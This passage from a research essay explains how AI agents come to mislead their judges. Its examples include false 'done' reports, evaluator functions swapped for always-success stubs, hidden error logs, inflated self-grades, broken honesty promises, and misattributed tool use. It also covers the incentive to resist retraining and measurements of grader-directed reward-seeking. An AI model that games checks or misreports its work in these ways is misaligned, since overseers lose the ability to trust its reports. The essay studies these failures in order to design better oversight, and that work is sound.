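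A coding agent that writes a report only for its judge can likewise fake what the judge sees without changing what it sees itself. The agent sees the test output, and the judge sees the agent's summary. If the agent writes "done" after a failure, it misleads the judge but loses no information itself, and if the report is the last thing it writes, none of its later actions depend on the text. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the net incentive to tamper is stronger when the agent and the reward function use different observations.

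A designer can restore some of the protection by making the agent work from its own summaries, as the coding agent did with its notes to itself. *Memo* (2025) trains an agent that periodically compresses its past observations into summary tokens, then acts on those summaries and its most recent observations without access to the older ones. But these tokens are internal codes that a judge can't read as a report, and the approach doesn't protect against a false closing message, because the agent doesn't act after sending it.

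### Rewarding the whole record

One remedy is a *history-based* reward function, which takes as input everything the agent has observed and done, so that $R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_t, A_t)$. Everitt and colleagues claim that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then some history-based reward function avoids input tampering. A deterministic policy picks exactly one action after each history, so the reward function can check whether the agent has followed the policy so far and reward it only if it has.

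On the diamond board, such a function gives reward only if the agent takes one step up, walks to the right and then stops. An agent that leaves this route to tape fake diamonds to its lens gets no reward, however good the picture looks. The record includes the agent's actions, so the tape can't hide the detour.

This argument comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which states it for any set of acceptable histories. It warns that a reward function learned from human feedback may not be able to represent the set, may need too much data to learn it, or may generalize badly to new histories. Everitt and colleagues add that a function that accepts only one policy is useless in practice, since programming the policy directly would usually be easier. Designers want a function that recognizes a finished job however the agent did it, so the function has to accept many histories,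 and some of them may contain fakes.

For a coding agent, a history-based judge would read the full log of commands, edits and outputs. In one of the cheating runs that METR published, a model's script replaced the function that evaluates its programs with a stub that always returned success, so the printed accuracy was always 1.0. A judge could find the stub by reading the script, but would see only a perfect score in the output.

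The formal argument assumes that the record of actions is accurate. In practice, software outside the agent's control has to write the log, and the log has to cover everything the agent can do. The judge must also understand the log, which is difficult for human raters who see only part of it.

The full log includes the agent's closing message, so giving the judge the log doesn't remove the report path. The claim is only that *some* function of the log gives no reward for tampering. A particular judge may still skim the commands and rely on the closing message.

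If logs are too long for everyday use, developers could read them in training and rely on summaries later. *CoMem* (2026) trains a model to summarize an agent's history for a second, frozen model that has to act on it. The reward depends on whether the frozen model chooses the same action from the summary as it does from the full history. A similar scheme for reports would reward a summary when a judge who reads only the summary reaches the same verdict as a judge who reads the log. A false "done" would then earn no reward, as long as the judge who reads the log got the verdict right. The scheme still wouldn't penalize false details that didn't affect the verdict.

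### Rewarding the agent's belief

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a different remedy, computing an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of its raw observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he judges to be reasonably happy because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film doesn't affect this judgment, because he knows films are make-believe.

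In Hibbard's first formal example, an agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses a hidden binary variable. The hidden variable is a copy of what a visible variable was one step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching always guesses right. The agent can also replace what it sees with values of its own choice, but it doesn't, because it would then miss the 1% of the time when the visible variable departs from its usual pattern. By Hibbard's equations, its best guess would be right with probability 0.99 at first, 0.98 on the third guess made without seeing the variable and 0.97 on the fourth, and the probability would keep falling toward 0.5.

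Hibbard notes an exception. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it no longer gains anything by observing.

Everitt and colleagues turn the proposal into a *belief-based* reward. A belief state $B_t$ summarizes what the agent has inferred from its history, for example as a probability for each possible state of the world. The reward function takes $B_t$ as its input. An agent whose belief accounts for the fakes on its lens gains nothing from them, because they don't change where it believes the real diamond is.

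For the coding agent, the reward would depend on how probable the agent considers it that the bug is fixed:

```
effort --> outcome --> test output --> belief --> reward
outcome ··> wording --> report
```

The wording of the report does not affect the reward, so the agent has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth, as in the case where the judge never reads it.

How the reward depends on the belief also affects whether the agent checks its work. After full effort, the fix works with probability 0.7. If the reward equals the agent's probability of success, a perfect test would raise the reward to 1 in 70% of runs and lower it to 0 in the rest. The average is still 0.7, so the agent gains nothing by testing unless it can repair what it finds. If the reward is instead 1 when the probability is above 0.95 and 0 otherwise, an agent that doesn't test gets 0, and one that tests gets 0.7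 on average. Everitt and colleagues make the same point without numbers when they suggest rewarding the agent only when it is clear that it has completed the task.

The reward function must be able to interpret belief states. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can earn reward by getting into those states. The belief state must also contain the relevant fact. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent the real diamond's position, because the lens starts out clear and the agent can clear it again, but not to represent a bug that no test or user will ever reveal.

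Changing the *predictive model*, which produces the beliefs, creates another problem. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and a later model the same confidence as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behavior, even though nothing in the world had changed.

The effect on incentives depends on how the agent plans. If it takes into account that changing its model would change what it pursues, it may try to preserve its current model and so resist further training. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent lacks this incentive if it plans as though its current model would choose all its later actions. Their result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If a manager read the agent's beliefs and assigned jobs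 accordingly, those beliefs would influence later rewards much as a report does.

### Reading beliefs from a language model

A language model has no labeled list of probabilities that researchers can read, so they train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a claim is false.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes as rewards to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to retract or correct its own false claims. The probes learned to imitate a larger model that had labeled examples using web search. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinated claims. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own, and the rest came from it revising claims that the probes flagged. Computing the rewards for the first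 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 with the larger model as the judge.

The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. This keeps the meaning of the activations stable, but it makes the reward depend on how the copy represents the text rather than how the agent does. For general facts the difference may be small, since the two models start from the same training. For a work report it could be decisive, because a copy that reads "all tests pass" has no information about the three failures the agent saw unless it is also given the log. The report path is therefore back, since the agent's text still affects the reward through the copy.

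Reading the trained agent's own activations would avoid this but bring back the problem of the changing model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to probes when a model is trained against them. The information a probe reads can move to a different direction in the activations, disappear from the layer, or survive in a form that a simple probe can't read. The original probe stayed largely reliable when training used its score only as a reward, but it could degrade badly when training also adjusted the network directly to change the score. In most settings, fitting a new simple probe recovered the information, which amounts to updating the reward function along with the predictive model, as Everitt and colleagues suggested. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) instead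 freezes its critic, which reads internal signals, so that the signals' calibration doesn't shift during training.

Ward and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The belief-based diagrams separate the predictive model from the agent's choices, but in a neural network trained on reward, different feedback would produce different weights and activations. They therefore argue that one should treat the network's internals as the decision. The interpretation then lies on a path from the decision to the reward, so the graph allows an incentive to fool the interpreter. How serious this is depends on how easily training can produce a model that does so. Prasad and colleagues found that their model learned to correct its claims rather than evade the probes, but they say that more optimization might change this.

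### What remains unsolved

Everitt and colleagues leave open whether history-based or belief-based rewards are easier to build. A history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based reward can, because the belief contains no information that the history lacks. But a belief is shorter and contains the information the agent uses to plan. The researchers suggest that the best reward functions may use both. Neither remedy stops an agent from replacing the reward function, because the original function can't penalize anything once it is gone. The researchers therefore combine these remedies with separate protections for the reward function.

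The analysis also assumes a single fixed task and an agent that learns while it is deployed. Everitt and colleagues call for experiments to check whether their designs work in practical algorithms.

The largest gap is reward misspecification. A reward function with perfect information may still reward the wrong thing. Suppose the judge can determine with certainty whether the coding agent's fix passes the tests, and the agent makes them pass by deleting a feature that the tests don't cover. The agent truthfully reports that all tests pass, and the judge rewards work that the user didn't want.

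## Human raters who see only part of the agent's log

Human raters rarely read an agent's full log, which can run to thousands of lines, and much of the agent's work happens in tools and on web pages that they never see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what an agent learns from such raters under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a person compares records of two attempts at a task and picks the one they prefer. An algorithm fits a reward function to many such choices, and training then pushes the agent to maximize it.

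### From true return to believed return

Let $s$ be the full sequence of states that the agent's environment passes through, including which packages end up on the machine and which errors occurred. The *return* $G(s)$ is the total reward that the sequence deserves by the rater's own values. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which gives a probability to each sequence $s'$ that might have produced it. The belief can be any distribution, sensible or not. The return that the rater assigns is the average under that belief:

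$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

The rater's choices are noisy. The probability of preferring $s$ to another sequence $\tilde s$ is $\sigma\big(\beta\,(G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tilde s))\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $\beta$ measures how reliably the rater picks the option that looks better. The standard algorithm uses the same formula but assumes that the rater saw everything. It works backward from the frequency of each choice to a difference in return, and so recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, while treating it as $G$. A policy $\pi$ trained on the result maximizes

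$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_{\text{obs}}(s)] \quad\text{instead of}\quad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G(s)].$$

Lang and colleagues prove that the two are equal if the rater knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly. Such a rater would know how often the agent has failed when it reports nothing, and would be right on average even without seeing anything. Real raters don't know the policy, which also keeps changing during training.

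### An agent that hides error messages

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a setting that discards error messages. The setting doesn't affect whether the installation works, and the log shows a success either way, but a failure then leaves no trace. The user dislikes hidden failures, so they cost a further 1. (The paper leaves this penalty variable, and its experiments with a corrected algorithm set it to 1.)

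With the log as the self-report, the graph is:

```
command --> CUDA result ----> log --> rater's belief --> reward
command --> error setting --> log
```

The installer writes the log, but the agent chooses the setting that determines what the log shows after a failure. The report path therefore runs from the command to the error setting, then to the log, and then to the reward. The CUDA result affects the reward only through the log.

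When the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped or failed and hid it. Let $p_{\text{hide}}$ be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure. A hidden failure returns $1-5-1=-5$ and stopping returns 1, so the rater values the silent log at $1 - 6p_{\text{hide}}$. The table shows the average returns in two of the settings Lang and colleagues tested.

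| After installing the drivers | True return (CUDA works 50% of the time, $p_{\text{hide}}=0.5$) | Believed return (same setting) | True return (CUDA works 10% of the time, $p_{\text{hide}}=0.9$) | Believed return (same setting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, with normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When CUDA works half the time, the agent should try it with a normal log, but training selects the policy that hides errors. A visible failure has a return of −4, and the rater values a silent log above that when $p_{\text{hide}}$ is below 5/6, so training rewards hiding errors. With a more suspicious rater, whose $p_{\text{hide}}$ is above 5/6, training would select the policy that keeps the normal log.

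The rater's suspicion doesn't help when CUDA works only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop, but stopping always produces the silent log, while a hidden attempt produces it 90% of the time and a visible success otherwise. The hidden attempt therefore looks better to the rater than stopping, however suspicious the rater is. If the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, the agent does best to attempt the installation visibly, losing 3.5 in true return to show that it wasn't hiding anything.

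### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error for each sequence:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)).$$

The paper writes $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for the averages under a policy $\pi$, and compares the trained policy with one that has the best true return.

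A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and believed return are both higher than the reference policy's. The agent that hides errors in the 50% setting does this, since it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the believed return from 3.5 to 4.5. An agent can meet this definition without intending to deceive anyone.

A policy shows *overjustification* if both its average underestimation error and its true return are lower than the reference policy's. The agent that makes the hopeless attempt reduces the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0, but its true return falls from 1 to −2.5. Informing the rater is a failure only because it lowers the true return. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

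The paper's other main example shows that a trusting rater can also cause problems. An agent has installed Python and can try to add NumPy, a Python library. The installation works half the time. Success earns a reward of 5 and failure subtracts 1, so an attempt is worth 2 on average. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can turn on a long success message, but this subtracts 1 because the user doesn't want to read it.

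If the rater is 90% sure that silence means success, the agent gets a believed return of 4.5 by doing nothing. If the rater is only 10% sure, silence gives a believed return of 0.5, so the agent turns on the long message. Its believed and true returns then both average 1.5, and it gives up 0.5 in true return so that the rater can see its success.

### The theorem

The main theorem assumes deterministic observations, meaning the same state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy $\pi^*$ that has the highest true return but not the highest believed return with a policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ that has the highest believed return but not the highest true return. Relative to $\pi^*$, $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

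The proof is short. For every sequence, $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$, and averaging over a policy gives

$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

Moving from $\pi^*$ to $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ raises the believed return $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers the true return $J$, so the right side increases. The left side must increase too, so either the overestimation error rises or the underestimation error falls. A rise in overestimation error, together with the higher believed return, is deceptive inflation. A fall in underestimation error, together with the lower true return, is overjustification.

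*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound. The trained policy's increase in evaluation error ($J_{\text{obs}}-J$) must be at least as large as the true return it gives up. In the 50% setting, hiding errors raises evaluation error by 1.5 and lowers true return by 0.5.

The theorem describes an ideal case in which raters choose by the formula above, the algorithm has unlimited comparisons, and training finds an optimal policy. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the rater optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

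Raters can't always avoid the problem by choosing differently. In another of the paper's examples, translated into coding terms, a real fix occasionally breaks in a way the rater can see, a stub always looks like a working fix, and doing nothing leaves the bug visible. If raters prefer what looks fixed, the stub is the best policy because it never visibly breaks. If they prefer the visible bug, doing nothing is best, so no consistent preference between the two appearances makes the real fix the best policy.

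The paper also assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment. This excludes agents that tell people directly how things went, such as one that manages your assets and assures you they are growing. But if a sent message counts as part of the state, the proof also covers closing messages. For the coding agent whose judge believed its report, working hard and reporting honestly had a true and a believed return of 0.6, while making little effort and always reporting "done" had a true return of 0.4 and a believed return of 1. The overestimation error therefore rises from 0 to 0.6, which is deceptive inflation.

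### Correcting for what the rater believed

An algorithm that knows the rater's beliefs can sometimes use them to interpret the rater's choices and recover the true return. Lang and colleagues give an example with two actions worth −1 and 2, where the rater's observation matches the action taken only two thirds of the time and the rater knows this. The rater values the two observations at 0 and 1, a difference of 1, but an algorithm that knows the error rate can recover the true difference of 3.

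Hidden information is harder to correct for than noise. Write $\mathbf{B}$ for the matrix of the rater's beliefs and $\Gamma$ for the matrix that adds up the rewards of single states into returns. Lang and colleagues prove that the rater's choices determine $G$ up to a constant and an element of

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

which they call the *ambiguity*. It contains every change to the return function that one could make by changing the rewards of states and that averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible log. The true return is recoverable, up to the constant, exactly when zero is the only such change.

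The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages. If the rater considers both cases equally likely, adding 100 to the value of success when the agent discards errors and subtracting 100 from its value when the agent doesn't would not change any of the rater's choices. An algorithm could therefore infer those values and train the agent to discard error messages, even if it is given the rater's exact beliefs.

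The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the rater can't tell a quiet success from no attempt. Other logs, which the rater can interpret with certainty, determine the value of stopping after Python. We can then use that value and the rater's valuation of the silent log to work out the value of a quiet success.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated rater in four settings of these two examples. The standard algorithm chose a suboptimal policy in all four, and the corrected one found the best policy in three. It failed in the 50% setting of the CUDA example, where the agent still hid errors. The theory predicts ambiguity in the 10% setting too, and the researchers attributed the success there to luck. They also constructed a case in which a return function that fits every choice leads to a worse policy than no correction.

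The correction doesn't need exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs. If there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. The larger difficulty is that nobody assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes human beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment cited in the paper, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated hand held the ball when it was only in front of it. An algorithm given the evaluators' beliefs could attribute their approval to the grasp they thought they saw, rather than to the hovering that actually occurred.

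In this model, the true return is a weighted sum of the features that are present, and the rater's score applies the same weights to the features the rater believes are present. The true return is recoverable if the real features of every sequence are a linear combination of the features that raters perceive across all observations. Suppose one feature is "the agent hid an error". If no log ever makes a rater suspect this, the ratings contain no information about how much the rater would mind it. The theory allows made-up observations, so designers could show raters an example in which the agent can be seen hiding an error. Lang and Forré also prove that a model with different features can replace the rater's own if it can represent the same returns and ratings. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. Li and colleagues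 object that the earlier kind of belief model requires someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks.

Another extension, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), studies an assistant that shares its user's goals completely and can control what the user sees. The paper shows that even this assistant sometimes does best to choose an action that gives the user less information than another action with the same effects. For instance, it may simplify a decision for a user who makes more mistakes when given all the details. A gap in a log is therefore not enough to show deceptive inflation, which also requires comparing true and believed returns.

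Raters can also learn more by waiting. *RLHS* (2025) points out that Lang and colleagues count the user's utility only during the interaction. A user who tries to run a program the next day will discover that CUDA is missing, so a rating given after that would depend on more than the log.

### Tests on trained models

Lang and colleagues' experiments use small environments with a few states, not language models. Over a range of penalties and beliefs, the agent in the CUDA example switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, the agent's behavior matched the predictions in all but four cases.

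Emmons and colleagues cite two 2024 experiments on language models, one by Wen and colleagues and one by Williams and colleagues, as evidence that optimizing for human feedback teaches models to mislead people. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, includes a case closer to a work report. An agent under evaluation pressure correctly diagnosed a code defect but left the file unchanged. It recognized that the visible tests couldn't expose the defect, and it overstated how much it had completed. Without the pressure, it truthfully reported that it had not delivered the fix. Because the pressure came from the situation, the case doesn't show what training on partial observations would do.

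Li and colleagues did train models, using automated rewards instead of human raters. They gave three small language models a question-answering task and a forbidden tool that provided the correct answers. After training for task success, the models used the tool in 99.7% to 100% of cases, up from less than 1%. They also falsely presented its output as the result of an ordinary web search in 5% to 15% of cases, compared with almost none before training.

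In a role-playing task where agents had to decide whether to admit misconduct or mistakes, deception rose after training from 88% to 93% for one model but fell from 81% to 77% and from 69% to 31% for the other two. These results don't support the paper's claim that training drove deception to nearly 100% on all its tasks.

The question-answering result supports the general prediction that training will exploit what the evaluation leaves out. It is weaker evidence about misleading reports, because rewarding correct answers does not obviously encourage a model to hide where they came from. Testing overjustification would require a task in which the agent can give up some of its true return to make good work visible, and raters who differ in what they assume when the log omits something.

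## Language models rewarded by the grade they give themselves

The human raters in the previous section saw at least part of what the agent had done. A model that grades its own answers needs no human rater, and developers increasingly use such grades in training because they cost almost nothing. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting, tests the extreme case, in which the grade a model gives its own answer is its entire reward. "Wireheading" means taking control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. The word comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains compulsively stimulated themselves.

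### The self-grading problem and the dominance lemma

The model reads a prompt $s$, writes an answer $y$ and then writes a grade $g$ between 0 and 1. The designers care about the true quality of the answer, $R^*(s,y)$, but the reward is $g$.

```
answer --> true quality
answer ··> choice of grade --> self-grade --> reward
```

The report path is the only way to the reward, and no arrow leaves the true quality.

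Africa and Ting prove a lemma for a wider class of problems, in which an agent acts over many steps and its reward at each step is computed from an observation. They call an action *task-focused* if it affects the observation only by changing the state of the world. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the lemma makes three assumptions:

1. Some action $a_w$ produces an expected reward of 1 in every state.
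2. Task-focused actions produce an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
3. The action $a_w$ is always available.

The lemma concludes that $a_w$ beats every task-focused action in every state. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. Choosing $a_w$ forever earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which no policy can exceed. An agent that takes a task-focused action now and behaves optimally afterward earns at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

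$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

For example, with $r_{\text{task}}=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.9$, $a_w$ is worth 10 and an honest step is worth at most 9.6. The discount factor cancels when the two values are compared, so a patient agent has the same reason to manipulate as an impatient one.

For the self-grading model, $a_w$ is any answer followed by a grade of 1. The second assumption matters most here, because a model that always answered correctly could accurately give itself a 1 every time, so it would gain nothing by inflating its grades.

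The lemma also ranks only grades. A grade of 1 earns the same reward whether it follows an excellent answer or nonsense. The coding agent with the credulous judge avoided effort because effort lowered its net reward, but a good answer doesn't lower the self-grading model's reward. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades but doesn't determine what happens to the answers.

### Three training conditions

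Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | external score |
| Honest | yes | external score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

"Honest" describes the reward in that condition. The model can still write any grade it likes.

The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. For summaries, the external score was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Training used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes the text the model just wrote more likely if its reward was above a running average. Each run lasted 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples, and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

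On summarization, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by ROUGE, was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20.

The paper measures *grade inflation* as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarization, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the reward ignored the grade. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was close to zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic, so on these clearer tasks the models barely overrated themselves unless the grade was the reward.

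### What the comparison identifies

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts and the same two steps, so self-evaluation alone can't explain the difference between them. In the graph, the arrow into the reward starts at the external score in Honest and at the self-grade in Selfgrade. The grades changed when the experimenters moved this arrow, which is direct evidence that models learn to use a report path.

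Moving the arrow, though, both gives the model control of its reward and removes the feedback that taught it to summarize. If accuracy in the Honest condition was near the Control condition's 0.20, an inflation of 0.55 implies an average grade of about 0.75. On that assumption, the grade rises by about 0.20 and accuracy falls by about 0.15 between the Honest and Selfgrade conditions, so roughly two fifths of the extra inflation comes from worse summaries rather than higher grades. A fourth condition that rewarded the model with the sum of the external score and the grade would separate the two effects.

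The remaining 0.55 is what one should expect from cutting the report path and doing nothing else, as in the coding agent's first graph. REINFORCE also updates the text of the grade in the Honest condition, but for a given answer every possible grade earns the same reward, so on average training leaves the model's initial overconfidence alone. (Correcting it would take a separate reward for accurate grades, which a later section covers.)

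I also doubt that all of the 0.55 is overconfidence. Good summaries rarely get close to 1 on ROUGE, because there are many ways to word the same news. A model that gives a decent summary 0.75 may be using a different scale from the scorer.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summarization because a model with a low expected true score shifts toward the certain payoff earlier in training. But the models may simply have inflated as much as they could on both tasks. A model that always writes 1 has an inflation of exactly one minus its accuracy, so 0.92 is the maximum for a model with 8% accuracy and 0.20 is the maximum for one with 80%.

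Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic in the Selfgrade condition while inflating its grades. It could probably already add single digits, and nothing in training made it lose that skill. Once almost every grade is 1, rewards hardly differ from their running average, so the weights hardly change. The paper suggests instead that a capable model may treat the task and the manipulation as two sources of reward that add up, but this condition did not reward correct sums.

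The experiments tested two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three easy tasks, and the models could manipulate the reward by writing a higher number in a space made for it. An agent that writes a closing message in prose has to discover which claims raise its reward. Africa and Ting say that larger models might resist inflating their grades or do it more subtly. They also warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even when the grades don't affect its reward, as in the earlier example of the coding agent's manager.

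### Whether larger models learn to follow the grader

A small model that writes 1 more often after getting more reward for it may not represent the reward at all. A larger model could learn a more general strategy of predicting what the grader will reward and producing it. Such a model might misreport in a task it had never trained on, simply because it predicted that a grader would read the report.

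*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behavior depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking usually can't be detected by observing behavior alone, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker acts the same way as a model that cares about the developers' wishes.

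The researchers therefore intervene on the beliefs. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite style, and the other copy's documents reverse this. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model uses style $f$ when the grader $G$ is said to prefer it and the other party $D$ to prefer the alternative, the measure is

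$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers added the opposing party because early trials, which described only one party's wishes, had failed. Models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a shift toward the grader's preferred style could have been an attempt to please the user. Putting the preference in the prompt would create another problem, since a capable model may recognize the prompt as a test. To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

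They then applied it to checkpoints (saved stages) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader over other parties tended to grow during training, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Preferences between two non-grader parties changed comparatively little.

In one test that comes closer to misreporting, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can complete its task only by breaking that promise.

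| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents stated that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The late checkpoint mostly followed the grader either way, so it was honest when it believed that honesty scored well but that its developers wanted the task done.

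The 87% is close to the rate before the model read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion didn't make the late checkpoint more dishonest. The opposite belief nearly stopped the lying. Both beliefs reduced lying in the early checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues attribute this reduction to the documents, which they think drew the model's attention to honesty.

Some of the checkpoints' written reasoning is consistent with this account. In an example the researchers say they picked for effect, a user asks for an odd number, but metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model's reasoning mentions the conflict, and its answer is an even number.

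Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to graders in general. On average, ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, while a version trained to exploit flawed tests shifted by 86 points.

These findings have not been shown to hold for reinforcement learning in general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, but the effect didn't appear.

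A related experiment suggests that the tendency can depend on whether a grader seems to be present. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot until the experimenters told it it would be graded and made a grader visible.

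When a model of this kind writes a work report, its honesty may depend more on whether it believes the judge reads the report than on whether the judge does. If the designers keep the report from the judge, and so delete that arrow from their causal graph, the model may still believe the judge reads it.

Released models also go through training that the o3 checkpoints lacked. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports how often the security startup Gray Swan found agents cheating in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other developers had rates in double figures. Low rates are good news, but alone they don't show whether a model avoids cheating because it dislikes it or because it expects the grader to catch it.

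### Why training spreads a habit

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training, so that researchers can test arguments about those pressures.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. The paper uses the equation with reward in place of reproductive success. In a small simulation, the reward depends only on the hidden quality of an action, but the trait still changes during training if it is correlated with quality. If no action displays the trait, it cannot spread or decline.

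For the coding agent whose judge believed its report, the reward on a failed run is 1 if the report reads "done" and 0 otherwise. If the agent writes "done" after a failure with probability $b$, the covariance across failed runs between writing it and earning the reward is $b(1-b)$. This is 0 for an agent that never makes a false claim, 0.0099 for one that does so 1% of the time and 0.25 at 50%. Training therefore gets a much stronger signal to reinforce false claims from an agent that already makes them fairly often than from one that almost never does. The lemma doesn't cover this difference because it describes only the best policy, not how often the untrained model tries it.

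Training can also make confident reports more common through correlation, even when the reports don't affect the reward. A single tendency in the network might make an agent both attempt more fixes and describe them more boldly. If attempting more fixes earns more reward from a judge that only runs tests, the bold descriptions could become more common too.

The same reasoning may explain why training could favor reward-seeking over narrower tricks. A trick that works in one environment earns reward only there, while working out what the grader scores highly earns reward almost everywhere. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and in its toy model enough diversity can compensate for a low starting probability. Højmark and colleagues predict, for similar reasons, that reward-seeking will increase as developers scale up reinforcement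 learning. Their o3 results fit this prediction, but they compare stages of one run, so they don't isolate the effect of diversity.

### An agent that rates each of its steps

Nobody would train a useful agent on a self-grade alone, but some current methods mix the agent's own assessment with an external reward. They do this because a long task often gives only one reward, at the end, and that reward doesn't indicate which steps helped.

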